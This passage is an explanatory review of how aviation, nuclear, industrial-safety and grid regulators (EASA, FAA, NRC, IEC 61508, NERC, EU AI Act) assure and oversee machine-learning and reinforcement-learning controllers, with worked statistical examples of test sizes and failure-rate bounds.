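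The process starts with the operational design domain, which for a runway detector might specify the distance to the runway, approach angle, light, weather and types of runway. These boundaries partly replace traceability, because an assessor who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least check that the developer declared and tested the conditions in which it occurred. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) derives such a domain for a collision avoidance system by describing the intended operation, dividing the system into functions, and working out from these what the learned part will encounter.

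A data set must be complete, meaning that it covers the whole domain, and representative, meaning that conditions occur in it as often as they do in service. These aims can conflict. If there is snow on 1% of approaches, a representative set of 10,000 images contains only 100 with snow. By the zero-failure bound, a detector that gets all 100 right could still fail on up to 3% of snowy images. The developer can collect a larger share of snowy images than occurs in service, then give them less weight when calculating the average error, as in importance sampling. The developer also needs to check the labels, because a network trained on misplaced runway corners will learn to misplace them.

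The developer then records how training will work, including the type of network, the measure of error and the rule for choosing among candidates, and trains the model. Verification of the trained model has to show that it generalises, meaning that it performs about as well on new cases from the domain as on the ones it has seen. With n independent test cases that played no part in training, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than

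√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

is at most δ. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the developer needs about 15,000 cases.

Without separate test data, the bound has to allow for every network that training could have produced. A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the margin becomes

√((416,000 ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The same guarantee then takes about 1.4 billion cases. More refined bounds can reduce this number, but the gap is why regulators insist on keeping test data separate from training data. Even a separate test set loses some of its value with repeated use. If a team tries 1,000 networks on the same cases and keeps the best, it needs about 50,000 cases instead of 15,000. This is partly why the W-shaped process includes an independent check of the data and the learning.

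These formulas also assume that the cases are independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 3,600 during a two-minute approach, but they all show the same runway in the same weather. For questions about runways and weather, they are much closer to one case than to 3,600.

Generalisation describes average performance, so EASA also requires evidence of robustness, meaning that small changes to the input do not cause large changes in the output and that the model handles unusual conditions. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, lists the expected evidence as measurable generalisation bounds, verification against a formal specification, and stable behaviour throughout the domain, including its edges and corners. It concludes that statistical testing alone cannot provide this evidence, because no finite test set covers every input. Formal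 verification can supply some of it, but only for properties that somebody can write down.

Engineers then transfer the model to flight hardware, which may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The lower precision changes the scores slightly, so they verify the implemented model as well as the trained one, then test it as part of the whole system. From this point, the ordinary rules for software and hardware apply again.

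Learning assurance continues after approval. EASA suggests that regulators ask how an operator will detect worsening performance, changes in the incoming data, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour. For instance, a new kind of runway lighting could put an unchanged detector outside its declared domain.

### EASA's levels of AI

The assurance level determines how much of this evidence a developer needs. EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The table follows EASA's September paper, with the subdivisions from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarizes the agency's latest concept paper.

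| Level | What the AI does | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive or analyse | Makes every decision |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically to help with the person's task | Oversees and can override |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person and works towards it jointly | Oversees and can override |
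| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during the operation |

For example, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to suggest hazards from past incident reports. Its developers place it in Level 1A because an analyst reviews every suggestion before it enters a safety assessment.

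A network that gave ACAS Xa's advisories to a pilot would probably be Level 1B, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre. On an unmanned aircraft that flies the manoeuvre itself, the same network would be Level 2 or 3, depending on who monitors it. A wrong advisory could cause the same harm in both cases, so the AI level cannot replace the development assurance level. A low AI level also does not guarantee a meaningful human check. A pilot with about five seconds to respond to an advisory has little chance to evaluate it, and EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

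### Proposed rules for supervised learning

EASA set up an internal AI task force in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). The following month, Thales, a French avionics supplier, first approached the agency about a cockpit with an AI assistant (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA published its first concept paper, for Level 1 systems, in December 2021 and a second, which added Level 2, in March 2024. EASA described the second as a usable set of objectives but not yet definitive guidance.

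The concept papers are not law, but EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions. These are extra requirements for a design with features that the existing rules did not anticipate.

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first formal proposal for rules on AI. According to EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the proposal builds on the second concept paper and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* states that it applies to supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA left reinforcement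 learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI for later.

Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management. For now, the developer of an RL controller has to agree with the agency on the evidence for each project.

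### Reinforcement learning and Level 3

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 for ten weeks of comments. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said the draft broadens the guidance to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent.

The draft offers two forms of oversight for Level 3. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring instead, much as in runtime assurance. Remote oversight has to give the person time to understand what is happening. If that takes 20 seconds, the system has to predict its own difficulties early enough to raise the alert at least 20 seconds before the last moment for a safe recovery.

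For RL, the most important change in the draft is that it requires training scenarios, as well as training data, to be correct, complete and representative. An RL policy usually has no fixed data set for an assessor to inspect, because it learns from experience it generates in a simulator, and the scenarios determine what that experience can include. An assessor therefore has to examine the simulator, the reward and the finished policy, each of which raises a problem that supervised learning mostly avoids.

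The simulator takes the place of the data, so an error in it affects both training and any test that uses it. A second simulator, built separately, would give a more independent test, and flight data could show where both simulators are wrong in the same way. Representative scenarios are also harder to define. Replacing one runway detector with another hardly changes the images the camera records, but a new policy takes the aircraft into different states, so scenarios that were representative under the old policy may not be under the new one.

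The reward is the closest thing an RL policy has to a specification, and it sets an exchange rate between outcomes. With a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision and 0.001 for an alert, an optimal policy will issue up to 1,000 alerts to prevent one near mid-air collision. A safety requirement instead sets a limit, such as one failure in 10 million flight hours, and a policy that is optimal for its reward can still exceed that limit. The developer therefore has to verify the trained policy against the requirements directly, because a high reward does not show that the policy meets them.

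Researchers outside the regulators have proposed processes that cover these points. The one that Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, presents has six steps:

1. Set the requirements.
2. Implement the algorithm and the simulation environment.
3. Define the reward and cost functions together with the safety requirements.
4. Train the policy.
5. Evaluate and validate the result.
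6. Compare the trained policies and qualify one.

Putting the reward and the safety requirements in the same step is sensible because designers must then compare them before training starts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to RL. In the adapted method, developers revise the safety argument repeatedly. The paper demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. Such a vehicle is very different from an aircraft, and no aviation regulator has adopted either process.

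### A joint standard still in draft

Regulators prefer to recognise an industry standard, as they did with DO-178C, instead of writing every technical detail themselves. For machine learning, that standard is to be a single text, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It comes from a joint group of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics.

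The group has narrowed its ambitions. It released a draft for comment in August 2025, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) gave the draft's title as a "process standard" for the development and certification of products "implementing AI". The current title refers to development and assurance "considerations" for systems that use machine learning. The first edition concentrates on supervised learning, which suits most near-term uses, such as detecting runways or predicting when a part will wear out.

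ED-324 was originally scheduled for publication in June 2026. That month, ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, listed it as planned for the end of the year. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026 and says the group will next meet on 7 December. A separate report, with a target date of 30 June 2027, is meant only to identify what the standard lacks for RL, so an agreed standard for RL policies will take longer.

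### The FAA's approach

EASA has mostly developed a general framework first and turned to applications later, while the FAA starts from the applications. When a company applies to certify a system with a learned component, the FAA uses an issue paper to record the questions that existing rules leave open, and agrees with the company on how to answer them. The FAA expects general standards to develop from such cases. This lets a developer proceed before any AI rules exist, but other developers learn little if the agreement stays confidential.

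The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before use, and learning AI, which continues to change in operation. A frozen network fits the existing approach to software fairly well. Each version has its own set of evidence, and a retrained network is a new version that needs approval. If a network changes its weights in flight, the evidence applies to weights that the aircraft no longer uses. The developer would need a proof that covers every version the learning process could reach, or would have to keep the changes within limits that a conventional monitor enforces.

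A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input on the same hardware, although EUROCAE's working group describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Training does vary from run to run, but a regulator who approves only the finished weights can deal with that by treating the network from each run as a new product.

Some systems fall between the two categories. The later DIII-D policy for plasma rotation receives a summary of the discharge so far and adjusts its actions to it, although its weights never change. It is learned AI in the FAA's terms, but a test that always starts from the same summary would miss much of its behaviour, so frozen policies with memory need to be tested on whole sequences.

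The FAA also wants to use AI first where a failure would do little harm, then extend it to more critical functions as experience grows. This resembles the staged introduction that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out for new systems in general.

### Process evidence and failure rates

Learned components make it harder to avoid the old dispute over whether evidence about the development process can replace a failure rate. Supporters of process evidence can argue that careful work may leave conventional software with no dangerous faults, but they cannot argue this for a network that everyone expects to be wrong sometimes.

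Suppose a runway detector processes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, and gets one image in 100,000 wrong. It makes about one error per hour, however good its development process was. The safety assessment has to treat these errors like sensor faults and show that the rest of the system can tolerate them, which requires knowing the error rate.

An average error rate is not enough for the calculation, because errors in successive images are not independent. Ten images cover only a third of a second, so glare that causes an error in the first is still there in the tenth. If errors were independent, the chance that ten particular images in a row are all wrong would be 1 in 10⁵⁰, and a simple filter that waits for ten images to agree would solve the problem. The safety case depends on how long errors last and what causes them. An analyst is more likely to learn that from a careful study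 of the data than from one overall figure, which is a good argument for process evidence.

Confidence in DO-178C comes from decades of service with hand-written code, but learning assurance has no comparable record. Nobody knows how much its objectives reduce the rate of failure, or whether meeting twice as many of them would help. EASA accepts in its latest draft that no one can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. It is unclear how an assessor would compare that uncertainty with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

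The same draft proposes a "net safety benefit" rule, under which a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures alone would require. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a minimum level, and an EASA board would judge each case. The argument for the rule is that a demanding process can delay equipment that would save lives, and that counting only the harm from failures leaves out the harm from delay. One objection is that developers will usually estimate the benefit in simulation before the system enters service. An error in the simulator could then make the system look safer than it is and reduce the scrutiny that might have exposed the error.

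The draft also provides for shadow operations, in which a system runs on real flights without controlling anything. If 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a year without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 10⁻⁵ per hour. That meets the target for a major failure, but the target for a hazardous failure is 100 times stricter, so the rest of the confidence would have to come from process evidence.

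Shadow operations suit a runway detector, because the camera captures the same images whether or not anyone uses the detector's output. They are much less informative for an RL policy. If the policy proposes a left turn and the pilot turns right, the flight continues from a state the pilot chose, and the policy is never tested on the results of its own decision. A year of good proposals would show only how the policy responds to situations human pilots create. Engineers have to put the policy in control to find out where its own actions lead, first in a simulator and then in an aircraft with a safety pilot or a guard that can take over.

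## What nuclear and grid regulators require

An aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design covers every aircraft of that type. The energy sector has no single equivalent. Nuclear regulators license individual plants and examine their safety systems in detail. Refineries, chemical works and many other industrial plants follow IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it, which mainly covers the functions that prevent accidents. Grid authorities check whether the operator kept the grid within its limits, and mostly let the operator choose its own software. The same learned controller could therefore need years of review under one regime and almost none under another.

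### Nuclear design rules and learned controllers

Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, a series of independent layers that each limit the harm if the one before it fails. Ordinary control systems keep the reactor near its intended state. If they fail, protection systems shut the reactor down and cool it. The containment building holds in radioactive material if cooling fails, and emergency plans protect people nearby if some escapes. A learned controller would normally belong to the first layer, so a regulator's main concern is whether its errors could weaken the later layers.

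Safety systems must also keep working after any single component fails, so designers usually build in several identical channels. This redundancy protects against a broken sensor or a burnt-out circuit. But four copies of a neural network have the same weights, so if one misclassifies an unusual accident, the other three will too.

Diversity is the usual protection against a fault shared by every copy of a system. US reviewers have traditionally asked applicants to assume that a software fault disables every channel of a digital protection system at once, and to show that different equipment would still limit the consequences. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) lists possible sources of diversity for learned components, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. It is unclear how much these would help, since Knight and Leveson's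 separately written programs still failed together. A conventional backup is easier to defend, but if it is good enough to satisfy the reviewer, there is less reason to have a learned protection system.

Regulators also require separation between ordinary control and protection. Under the US design criteria, if anything the two systems share is lost, the remaining protection system must still meet every requirement. Suppose a plant has three pressure sensors and trips the reactor when two of them read high, and a learned controller also uses the first sensor. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller raises the pressure to compensate, and the trip system has only two working sensors left. If another sensor fails, the one that remains cannot trip the reactor alone. With four sensors, two would still work after the same failures, and the reactor would trip.

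### Principles from three regulators

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, discusses how to apply such rules to AI. The paper is not binding, and if one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others do not have to accept it.

The regulators classify uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI tool that helps design a safety system could cause serious harm, but engineers have time to check its output. There may be no time to check the output of an AI-optimised control or protection algorithm, so either the AI has to work or a more robust system has to limit the damage when it fails.

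Even a use of AI that looks harmless can affect safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and some of those trips also trip the reactor. If reactor trips rise from one a year to two, the expected frequency of failed trips doubles, even though the protection system is unchanged.

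The regulators recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, and warn that AI may complicate an otherwise straightforward system. If a plant uses AI, conventional equipment can restrict its inputs and outputs. If every output they allow is safe, the safety case can be based on these restrictions instead of the network. The weak auxiliary rod in the PUR-1 test is an example.

According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. Taken literally, this is overstated. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure would put the probability below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, just as for any other software. But it is hard to show that the tests resemble real accidents, because most plants have had no serious accidents to compare them with.

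The paper also covers reactor operators. They can memorise the logic circuits behind their displays and notice when one misbehaves, but they cannot do this with a neural network. They may second-guess everything it recommends, or trust it so completely that they stop checking. If they stop checking, the plant loses a layer of defence that may still be counted in its safety case.

### The NRC looks for gaps in its own rules

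In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to assess whether its rules could accommodate AI. A contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC published the report in October 2024 and says it found the rules "generally sufficient", with some areas that need clearer guidance.

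Nuclear Engineering International reports that the contractor found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The most important for learned controllers are these:

- **Manual actions.** Many guides assume that a person carries out a task, so they conflict with a system that does it automatically.
- **Autonomous operation.** Guides on control rooms explain how to keep the air breathable and radiation low for the staff. If nobody is in the room, the guidance may need to concentrate on protecting the equipment.
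- **Periodic testing.** This category contains the most guides. They assume that people do the testing, monitoring and reporting.
- **Safety software.** The contractor considered the existing guides adequate for AI as well as other software, but suggested that they may need additions.

Periodic testing is a further problem that a change of wording would not solve. A technician can test a conventional trip by feeding in a rising signal and checking that it acts at the right value. If it does, it should also act at higher values. A neural network that responds correctly to ten test signals may still fail on another, so the plant would need a different kind of test and a different tester.

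Most NRC regulations require an action without specifying that a person must perform it. They also leave the method of calculation open, with a few exceptions, such as the requirement that models of emergency core cooling be based on physics. The rules for operating existing reactors do require people. They allow automatic control, but only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect the reactor's power, and one must be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

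The contractor recommended new general guides on problems that affect many applications, such as data quality, tests for rare events and fail-safe design. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists new regulations, reliance on industry standards and no change among the least preferred. The group favoured staff guidance, with each technical area choosing the kind that suits it. Dennis notes that until such guidance exists, applicants and reviewers will find it hard to judge whether an application is complete.

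### Is AI in nuclear plants unregulated?

NRC regulations do not explicitly address AI or autonomous control. The NRC says it evaluates AI tools within the activities it already regulates and does not regulate AI as a standalone technology. A learned controller that affected a reactor's safety would have to meet the same requirements as any other digital system.

This is a good answer to the claim that a plant could install whatever it liked, but it is less convincing on how anyone would show that a learned system meets the requirements. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis similarly called the regulations fairly flexible but said verifying qualities such as explainability was more complicated.

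The rules are changing. Part 53 is a newer licensing route for reactors of any technology that relies more on each plant's own risk analysis than on rules written for large water-cooled reactors. The NRC's 2024 proposal for Part 53 included a simpler form of operator licensing for plants that need no human action to stay safe. In May 2025, an executive order gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations as a whole. Neither change includes a test for learned controllers. But a controller's mistakes should matter less in a reactor that stays safe whatever its operators do, provided the controller cannot disable the features that make the reactor safe.

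In response to an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies, including ordinary ones.

### A mock safety case for AI monitoring

In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) RegLab project, regulators practised with plant operators and developers on an invented case, an AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how the participants wrote the case, which covered safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, and then examined it in two workshops.

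An AI system that only monitors a plant can still affect safety if operators use it to justify running closer to a limit. Suppose a temperature must stay below 300 degrees, and operators allow a 10-degree margin for uncertainty. If the monitor seems to cut the uncertainty to 4 degrees, they could run at 296 instead of 290. An error of 7 degrees, which the original margin would have covered, would then take the plant over the limit.

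For uses like this, participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers. For example, fixed rules or a physics model could check the AI's output, and tight boundaries could keep the system from operating outside the conditions in its training data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives the participants' main conclusion that explainability is essential but not enough on its own when the safety implications are high. An explanation may help an engineer find a mistake, but it doesn't stop the mistake from affecting the plant.

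Participants also asked how legal responsibility would change if regulators could see live plant data. A regulator who receives the same warning as the operator and does nothing might share the blame. The project recommended further work on AI verification, data and the limits of acceptable use. The exercise was useful practice, but nobody had to approve a real system, and the AI did not control anything.

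### Safety functions in industrial plants

Under IEC 61508, engineers start from a hazard and work out how much risk a safety function must remove. In a hypothetical example, pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once every two years. A relief valve fails to open once in 100 demands, which leaves one dangerous event every 200 years. If the company will tolerate only one every 100,000 years, an automatic shutdown function must fail no more than once in 500 demands. That failure rate is in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

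Now suppose the company installs a learned controller that runs the process more efficiently but closer to its limits, so that dangerous pressure rises occur five times a year. The shutdown function must then fail no more than once in 5,000 demands, which requires SIL 3. Although the controller performs no safety function, installing it means the shutdown function must be ten times as reliable as before, which probably makes it more expensive.

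IEC 61508 has long discouraged AI inside safety functions. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the software part of the standard recommends against AI above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. A developer can still use AI above SIL 1 by justifying the choice to an assessor. The entry concerns AI used to correct faults, so it was not written with today's learned controllers in mind.

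Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, recalls that many of them questioned the use of programmable controllers for safety in the 1980s. They knew how to check hardwired relays, but faults in software could go unnoticed for years, and it was easy to change by mistake. Industry then spent years developing better methods, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. The comparison gives some reason for optimism about AI, but engineers could read a program's logic line by line, which they can't do with a learned model.

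### Classifying a use of AI

The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an attempt to fit AI into this framework. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report's example scheme first classifies a use of AI by its role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
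| A2 | Works in a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system whose resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related system, without automatic decisions |
| C | Has no safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Has no safety function and cannot affect one, because of sufficient separation |

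The scheme then classifies technology by how well existing methods can assure it. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but extra requirements and methods can make up for this. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The assumption at levels A to C is that all learning stops before the system enters service.

Suppose the company wants to replace the fixed pressure limit in its shutdown function with a neural network that combines 20 measurements and detects a dangerous rise earlier. The network would trigger shutdowns by itself, so its usage level is A1. The code that runs the network could be Class I, because engineers can review it like any other program. The trained model is Class II at best. To place it there, the developer must identify the properties that existing standards don't cover, such as correct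 behaviour in every kind of pressure rise, and find methods to demonstrate them. If the developer can't, the model is Class III, and the scheme offers no way to use it at level A1.

Under the scheme, an A1 system in Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer still has to work out. Testing could contribute more here than in aviation. By the zero-failure bound, about 1,500 representative pressure rises without a missed shutdown would support the target of one failure in 500. A simulator could produce them in a day, but the developer would also have to show that the simulated rises were realistic.

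An easier option is for the company to keep the fixed limit as it is and let the network shut the process down earlier. If the network missed a dangerous rise, the fixed limit would still act. This design would probably put the network in level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical. The company would no longer need to prove that the network met SIL 2, and would lose little apart from some unnecessary shutdowns.

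TR 5469 describes runtime assurance of this kind in general terms. In *AI and Functional safety* (2024), Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig propose adding a separate component to monitor the AI for changes in its data and performance, and another to retrain it, both under human supervision. They point out that existing functional safety standards do not cover the extra stages AI needs, such as preparing data and deciding when to retrain.

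Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that the approach in TR 5469 does not directly apply to adaptive flight controllers. The report describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. An adaptive flight controller instead sends commands to the aircraft, and these change what its sensors measure next. The report gives prediction only as an example of an output, so commands could count as another. But the objection raises a real difficulty for any policy trained with reinforcement learning (RL), since checking its outputs one at a time does not show the combined effect of a series of them.

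TR 5469 only provides information, but its successor, TS 22440, will also set requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. These requirements will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Part 3 will give examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026.

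### Grid rules apply to results

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the companies that run the grid. These standards mostly specify results. For example, if the flow on a critical part of the grid exceeds its limit, the operator must bring it back within a set time of no more than 30 minutes. The standards apply equally whether an experienced person, a conventional optimiser or a neural network chose the action that caused the problem.

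This approach lets operators adopt better tools without waiting for a regulator to understand them, but good results provide little evidence about rare failures. If a company runs a learned controller for ten years without a major blackout, the zero-failure bound still allows a rate of about one every three years. The standards require operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, including what would happen if equipment failed. But a controller that acted every five minutes, like those in RTE's competitions, could make six changes between assessments.

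The standards also require grid companies to staff their real-time control positions with NERC-certified operators, so a company could not leave the control room to an algorithm alone. NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats these tools mainly as support for human operators, but it is guidance and adds no enforceable requirement.

More recent guidance comes from Idaho National Laboratory. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write that AI is not widely regulated in the electricity sector and expect standards to develop more slowly than the technology. They recommend matching safeguards to the consequences of a mistake. AI that writes energy reports for customers needs little supervision, but AI that operates protective equipment may need a conventional fallback and a manual mode.

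Stewart and colleagues also note that large utilities can test several tools and ask suppliers for changes, while small ones often have to buy what is available. They add that some small utilities face less regulation because their equipment is less critical. These utilities may therefore be freer to install a learned controller, even though they are less able to examine it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system itself, in addition to any rules for the plant or grid. Myklebust and colleagues quote the part of the Act that classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An AI system that disconnects equipment to prevent a fire would be a clear case, while one that only forecasts electricity prices would normally fall outside the category. A learned switching policy is harder to classify because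 its purpose may be to reduce costs, but a serious mistake could black out a hospital.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. The company that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor its performance. In the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of AI for critical infrastructure can assess their own compliance without an outside body. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

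A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the law. IEC 61508 was not harmonised under EU product law when *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) examined the draft Act, although companies could still use it to support their claims. Myklebust and colleagues show a possible path from TR 5469 through TS 22440 to a harmonised European standard. Until one exists, a company could meet SIL 2 and still have to argue separately that it complies with the Act.

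### Evidence and responsibility

| Regime | Main evidence | Who answers to the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | Analysis of the plant and its independent safety systems | The licence holder |
| IEC 61508 and related standards | Failure calculations, development records and a safety assessment | Usually the plant's owner, with the supplier responsible for its own claims |
| NERC standards | Operating results, grid assessments and certified staff | The grid company |
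| EU AI Act | Records of risk management, data, testing and human oversight | The provider for the system, and the user for how it operates it |

The nuclear and industrial regimes are the most similar to aviation's because they require evidence before a system can cause harm. But much of their evidence comes from the equipment around the learned component, whereas EASA's learning assurance examines the data and training directly. The AI Act also covers data and training, but it sets no target failure rate. NERC has the best evidence of actual performance, but it receives much of that evidence too late to prevent the first accident.

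None of these regimes lets a company avoid responsibility by blaming an algorithm. If a purchased controller overloads a power line, the grid company has to answer to NERC, even if the supplier keeps the training data and simulator secret. The company can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but it also needs access to the data and simulator before it switches the controller on. A small utility may not have enough bargaining power to get that access.

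Human approval is not a sufficient safeguard if the operator has too little time to check the recommendation. Suppose a controller recommends a switching action, and the operator has two minutes to accept it, but a proper check might take ten. If the operator accepts it and an accident follows, the operator's name will be in the log. An investigator who blamed the operator would miss the decision to allow only two minutes, which made the accident likely.
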